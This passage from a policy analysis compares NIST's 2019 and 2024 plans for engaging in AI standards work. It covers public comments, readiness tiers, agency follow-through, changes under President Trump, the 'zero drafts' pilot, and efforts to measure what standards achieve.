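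For the third group, NIST also had to choose how to deal with competing national frameworks. It had been publishing "crosswalks", which match the contents of one framework to another. Tabassi lists crosswalks between the AI RMF and Singapore's AI Verify in November 2023, and between the AI RMF and Japanese guidance in April 2024. NIST thought a single international standard would be more efficient and durable than many crosswalks, but much slower to produce. It therefore recommended taking shared ideas into standards committees sooner and continuing to write crosswalks in the meantime.

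The government actions have no deadlines or budgets. In the publication record, NIST promised a separate implementation plan describing what agencies would do over the following 180 days.

### What commenters asked for

NIST rearranged its topics after the comment period. According to JD Supra, the draft put incident response in the middle tier. The PSC (2024), a trade association for government contractors, asked NIST to prioritize it, and the final plan puts it in the top tier. NIST also added training data to the top tier and privacy to the entry on security. It moved reporting back to developers, previously a separate middle-tier topic, into the entry on transparency.

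In *Comments of the Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group*, M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, asked for standards for training data transparency and for proving that the data are authentic and intact. The new entry on training data partly meets this request. It covers data quality and the identification of data that developers may or may not use, but does not mention proof of authenticity. M3AAWG also asked for standards for red-teaming, which NIST left for further study, and common terms for AI-related fraud and abuse, which are absent from the final entry on terminology.

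Business groups disagreed about societal considerations. TechNet (2024), an association of technology executives, feared that these would distract from "consistent and unbiased evaluation methods" and wanted international agreements to rest on scientific practice. Business Roundtable, which represents more than 200 chief executives, was "particularly encouraged" by NIST's commitment to standards sensitive to them. NIST kept the societal considerations. Its examples of AI standards include tests for bias, which a committee cannot write without deciding what counts as unfair. TechNet's worry still has some force, since a committee could spend years arguing about values.

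NIST gave more weight to practical experience in the final plan. The draft, as TechNet quoted it, tied a standard's usefulness to its grounding in "the underpinning science". The final version of that sentence adds "stakeholders' real-world experiences", which fits TechNet's argument that standards must consider market needs. NIST also softened its wording on regulation. Miller quotes the draft as stating that government regulations "will" require some AI standards, and the final plan replaces "will" with "may".

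TechNet also wanted companies to have a voice when governments discuss standards with each other. The final plan includes an action to bring the private sector into existing government-to-government talks, with the State Department and the International Trade Administration as suggested leads. Business Roundtable asked NIST to emphasize America's collaborative model more, partly because it considered top-down systems slow. The final plan compares the U.S. system with those of the European Union and China but does not describe theirs as slower.

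Credo AI, which sells tools for AI governance, had less success with its more specific proposals. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, asked for clearer definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment". The final terminology entry includes none of these terms. The company also wanted a standard for auditing how organizations manage AI risks, but NIST added no such topic and left conformity assessment in the middle tier. NIST also did not adopt the suggestion that countries explore mutual recognition agreements, under which compliance in one country could count in another.

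NIST came closer to meeting two of Credo AI's other requests. Gamboa proposed that organizations voluntarily and anonymously share which standards they use. The final plan encourages potential users to help track adoption and share their experience, but does not mention anonymity. It also recommends workshops on AI standards with the Small Business Administration, much as Credo AI had wanted for smaller firms.

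The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) supported the draft's list of urgent topics but asked NIST to do more to build domestic capacity, such as offering grants that would let small and medium-sized firms attend international standards meetings. It recognized that NIST might need new money or authority from Congress to do this. The final plan offers small American firms training and handbooks but no grants, though it suggests using foreign assistance funds to support participants from partner countries.

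## Where the plans differ and what came of them

In 2024 NIST said its new plan expanded on the priorities it had set in 2019, and much of the reasoning is the same. In both plans, private organizations lead the drafting of standards and federal employees take part alongside other members. Both favor open, consensus-based committees and warn against writing a standard before researchers understand the subject. Neither plan gives agencies deadlines or money.

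NIST also reused some of its 2019 wording in 2024, with a small change that lowered the goal. In 2019 it wanted a "consistent" set of international rules for AI. In 2024 it would accept rules that were "consistent or at least interoperable". It reasoned that if countries base their regulations on the same concepts and measurements, companies can move between markets more easily even where the regulations differ.

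### Audience, topics and purpose

NIST addressed the 2019 plan to federal agencies. The order had asked for a plan for federal engagement, and NIST argued that agencies should help decide which standards to write because they are major developers and users of AI. NIST addressed the 2024 plan to everyone in the United States who works on AI standards, arguing that American leadership "hinges on engagement by stakeholders from across this ecosystem".

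The 2024 plan's wider audience fits the American system better, since companies lead most of the standards work, but it also makes the plan harder to check. Congress could ask agencies what they had done about the 2019 recommendations, but no company has to report whether it budgeted for standards staff, as NIST suggested. The 21 government actions in the 2024 plan only partly solve this problem.

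In 2019 NIST recorded whether standards existed in each area, called the result a "point-in-time" snapshot, and left agencies to choose among the areas according to their own needs. In 2024 it ranked topics instead, because it thought people working on standards would often need to concentrate on particular ones.

The ranking is more useful than the 2019 table to an agency with few staff. Eight of the nine areas in the table have identical entries, so it gives an agency no reason to prefer terminology to networking or safety. NIST wrote separately that some areas were more ready than others, but it did not say which mattered most.

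The plans differ most over the purpose of international work. In 2019 NIST wanted the government to advance AI standards "for U.S. economic and national security needs". It recommended exchanging information with like-minded countries. NIST's reason was that some governments use standards to support their own industries, and that this could hinder American interests.

In 2024 NIST wanted people from every region, including low- and middle-income countries, to help develop standards so that the standards would reflect their needs and be useful worldwide. President Biden's order had called for promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

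This is partly a difference of emphasis. In 2019 NIST already wanted standards to be globally relevant and non-discriminatory, and in 2024 it still suggested that the State Department agree on principles with allies. Broad participation can also serve American interests, because a widely adopted standard opens more markets to American firms. However, a larger committee with more varied concerns may take longer to agree, and NIST acknowledged in 2024 that international standards were already slow to produce.

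### Readiness in 2019 and 2024

| Subject | NIST's view in 2019 | NIST's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | More ready | Top tier |
| Data | More ready | Top tier for training data; middle tier for shared test datasets |
| Metrics and testing | More ready | Top tier, but red-teaming and some safety tests need more work |
| Risk management | Early stage | Top tier, except for setting risk tolerance |
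| Security | Early stage | Top tier |
| Explainability | Early stage | Bottom tier |
| Safety | Early stage | No separate topic |
| Networking | More ready | No separate topic |
| Human interaction (usability and accessibility) | More ready | No separate topic |
| Human-AI configuration (arranging people and AI to make decisions) | No separate area | Bottom tier |
| Origins of digital content; incident response | No separate area | Top tier |

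Risk management advanced the most. In 2019 NIST's only example of an available standard covered information security. By 2024 NIST could cite its own AI RMF and two ISO/IEC standards from 2023, one giving guidance on AI risk and the other covering management systems. For security, it cited its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems. NIST was thus judging readiness partly by its own output, although an international committee had also reached consensus on the two ISO/IEC standards.

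Explainability was still immature in 2024. NIST suggested that year that people discussing explainability standards consider whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits. If they can, the slow progress on explainability matters less.

Testing appears less advanced in the 2024 plan than in the 2019 plan, probably because the subject had grown. The 2019 entries covered metrics and performance testing in general, while the 2024 entry also included newer practices such as red-teaming.

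Some categories in the two plans have similar names but cover different subjects. In 2019, NIST used "human interaction" to mean usability and accessibility, which is not what "human-AI configuration" meant in 2024. Treating them as the same topic would wrongly suggest that it had fallen from nearly ready to immature. The rankings are not equivalent either, because a topic had to be urgent as well as have some scientific basis to reach the top tier in 2024.

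### What agencies did after 2019

A House committee praised the 2019 plan and told the Commerce Department to report on its progress. NIST responded on March 1, 2022. By then, the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee had created the post of federal AI standards coordinator, as the plan recommended, and chosen Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, to fill it. Agencies also formed an AI Standards Coordination Working Group in April 2021 to share their needs and coordinate government positions on draft standards.

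Tabassi's office surveyed agencies about their part in AI standards work. Nearly all said AI was relevant to their missions or operations, but their direct participation in standards was "minimal". Some saw value in doing more but lacked the resources. Several said their needs were too specific to their own operations to coordinate easily. Agencies consistently said they would need support from senior leaders. NIST did not publish the number of responses or any participation figures.

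This was a poor result for a plan that mainly aimed to deepen engagement. The plan also recommended a career path for standards experts, but in 2022 agencies were still reviewing their options, and NIST was working with the Office of Personnel Management on a new job category for AI. In 2024 NIST again urged agencies to make room for standards work in their budgets and staff incentives, which suggests the problem persisted.

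NIST made more visible progress on research. By 2022 it had written reports on bias, explainability, user trust and attacks on machine learning, and had held workshops on how to measure AI systems. In 2024 it cited its work on bias and attacks as a foundation for standards. This progress cannot all be attributed to the 2019 plan, because a 2021 defense law had also directed NIST to support standards for bias testing and to write what became the AI RMF.

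Other achievements in the NIST report have a weaker connection to the plan. NIST listed American support for the OECD's AI principles among the actions taken to carry out the fourth recommendation, but OECD members had adopted those principles before the plan came out. It also listed general research grants and a tool to help organizations plan their AI investments. A promised year-long study of China's role in international standards bodies over the previous decade was closer to the plan's aims.

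SC 42 had also made little progress on measurement, a research priority in the 2019 plan. By June 2024, only 3 of its 28 published projects focused on it. NIST listed classification performance, data quality and the robustness of neural networks among the subjects covered in published and unfinished work. The count is an imperfect test of the plan because the United States does not control SC 42, but it shows that NIST's recommendation to develop metrics had not yet led to many international standards.

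The coordination arrangements have lasted. A NIST fact sheet from about 2025 still describes NIST as the federal AI standards coordinator. Dunietz's 2026 slides, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, list the working group among the sources of advice for NIST's current drafting project.

### The 2024 plan under President Trump

NIST's 180-day report to the President on the 2024 plan was due on January 22, 2025. Two days earlier, President Trump revoked the Biden order that required it.

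It is unclear whether NIST ever submitted the report. The original NIST publication record referred to steps agencies would take over the next 180 days. NIST's abstract for the 2025 edition mentions neither these steps nor a completed report.

NIST published the new edition in April 2025 with "minor editorial updates", and without Tabassi among the authors.

NIST kept the plan available after the order behind it was revoked. Its record for the plan still lists the State Department and USAID as contributors and "diverse multistakeholder engagement" as a keyword.

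The administration's aims for standards work did change. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in standards bodies to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also supported cooperation among like-minded nations, a phrase NIST had used in 2019. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 slide deck, quotes this passage.

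On the day the Action Plan came out, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). He wanted American AI technologies, standards and governance models to be "adopted worldwide", and put the Secretary of State in charge of a strategy to promote them. This is in tension with NIST's 2024 argument that a standard spreads more easily when it does not seem to favor a particular country. Foreign governments may hesitate to adopt a standard that Washington presents as an American export.

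China is also seeking influence over AI standards. In November 2026, its officials said it was leading work on 29 basic international AI standards and coordinating 49 more for particular industries (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). One official added that European bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality as a technical reference for assessing compliance. Leading a project gives a country influence over the first draft, but other members can still object, so these numbers do not show whose interests the finished standards serve.

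NIST still uses the 2024 priorities. The March 2026 slides show the same three tiers, with energy use and conformity assessment in the middle and explainability at the bottom. But they give a new purpose, which is to make the United States preeminent in AI standards and counter its adversaries' growing influence. NIST still supports voluntary standards led by industry, and it encourages participants to form coalitions against "ill-founded work".

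The slides also list 15 international projects or series to which NIST contributes, nearly all in SC 42. At least four concern testing or metrics. Some involve subjects that NIST considered unready in 2024, including two documents on red-teaming and one on conformity assessment. The science may have advanced since then, or the committees may have decided not to wait for it.

### Zero drafts

NIST's main new effort is a pilot project to write "zero drafts", detailed proposals that a standards committee can use as a starting point. NIST first presented the idea in September 2024, while Biden was president, according to CADE's *NIST launches AI standards 'Zero Drafts' pilot project*. It launched the pilot in March 2025 under Trump.

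The project responds to two demands that are hard to meet together. People want AI standards quickly, but they also want advice from many kinds of experts, including some who do not usually join standards committees. NIST therefore collects views before the formal process begins:

1. It proposes topics and asks the public which to choose.
2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it in response to comments.
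4. It submits the result to an SDO, whose members can change it before they approve a standard.

NIST offered four topics, each matching an entry in the top tier of the 2024 plan. It chose documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing. NIST may return to the other two, terminology and ways to reduce the risks of synthetic content, if it extends the pilot.

The documentation project is further ahead. On July 30, 2026, NIST released a first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), and asked for comments by September 16. The draft offers templates that let developers describe their models and datasets in a comparable way, and advice on common tradeoffs. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), the templates could particularly help organizations that cannot afford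 to create their own.

According to its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST plans to send the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. The pilot took almost 17 months to produce its first full draft, and the formal process had still not begun. Early agreement on the text may save the committee time, but members who took no part in the pilot can reopen its decisions. If they do, NIST will have added a stage without shortening the rest of the process.

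The testing project was still an outline at the end of July 2026. NIST intends it to give organizations a general framework for planning tests and does not plan to focus on specific methods, so even the finished version will not settle how to red-team a model or test for a particular danger.

### Other top-tier topics in 2026

In August 2026, NIST released a first draft of NIST AI 200-2, a framework for designing evaluations around an organization's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gave October 6 as the deadline for comments. NIST had cited this document in 2024, when it was still unpublished, as part of the foundation for testing standards. The draft took two more years to appear, which is further reason to doubt that testing was as ready as its place in the top tier implied.

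Incident response has also moved slowly. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists work still to do, such as updating the agency's cybersecurity guidelines and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. However, NIST is already editing a project in the standards committee SC 42 on a common data format for reporting AI incidents.

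Security standards have more existing work to build on. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, this time focusing on AI agents, and invited comments until December 18. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform other standards. The revision also shows that a topic can need more research after NIST has judged it ready, in this case because the systems that people want to secure have changed.

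President Trump complicated the terminology on September 29, 2026, by ordering agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or "SI". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use the old term.

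NIST adopted "SI", for "superintelligence", in its November publications, while SC 42's standards use "AI". "Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so foreign readers may misunderstand which systems NIST means. In 2024 NIST had argued that agreed terms would bring quick benefits because many other standards and policies depend on them.

### Measuring what standards achieve

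In the 2024 plan, NIST also called for research on whether AI standards work. It noted that most studies look at particular examples, such as its own study estimating that developing one encryption standard had produced $250 billion in economic benefits over 20 years. Earlier in 2024, an advisory committee had told NIST to develop a common way to measure the value of standards.

NIST then commissioned a report from Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards development affects innovation and trust. The report does not necessarily represent NIST's views, but it draws heavily on the 2024 plan and lists six of that plan's eight top-tier topics as urgent.

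Lane proposed that evaluators first set out how a standard is supposed to produce its benefits, from the money and expertise invested to the final effect on users. They would then collect data before and after the standard appears, and compare organizations affected by it with similar unaffected ones. For example, an evaluator could check whether buyers trust a developer more after it adopts standard documentation. But careful developers may adopt the standard first, and buyers may already have trusted them more.

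Because a full evaluation can be expensive, Lane recommended doing a feasibility study first and suggested using existing data to reduce the cost. She also warned that standards can do harm, for instance when governments use them to keep foreign products out of a market. Her report offers a structure for such studies but does not evaluate any AI standard.
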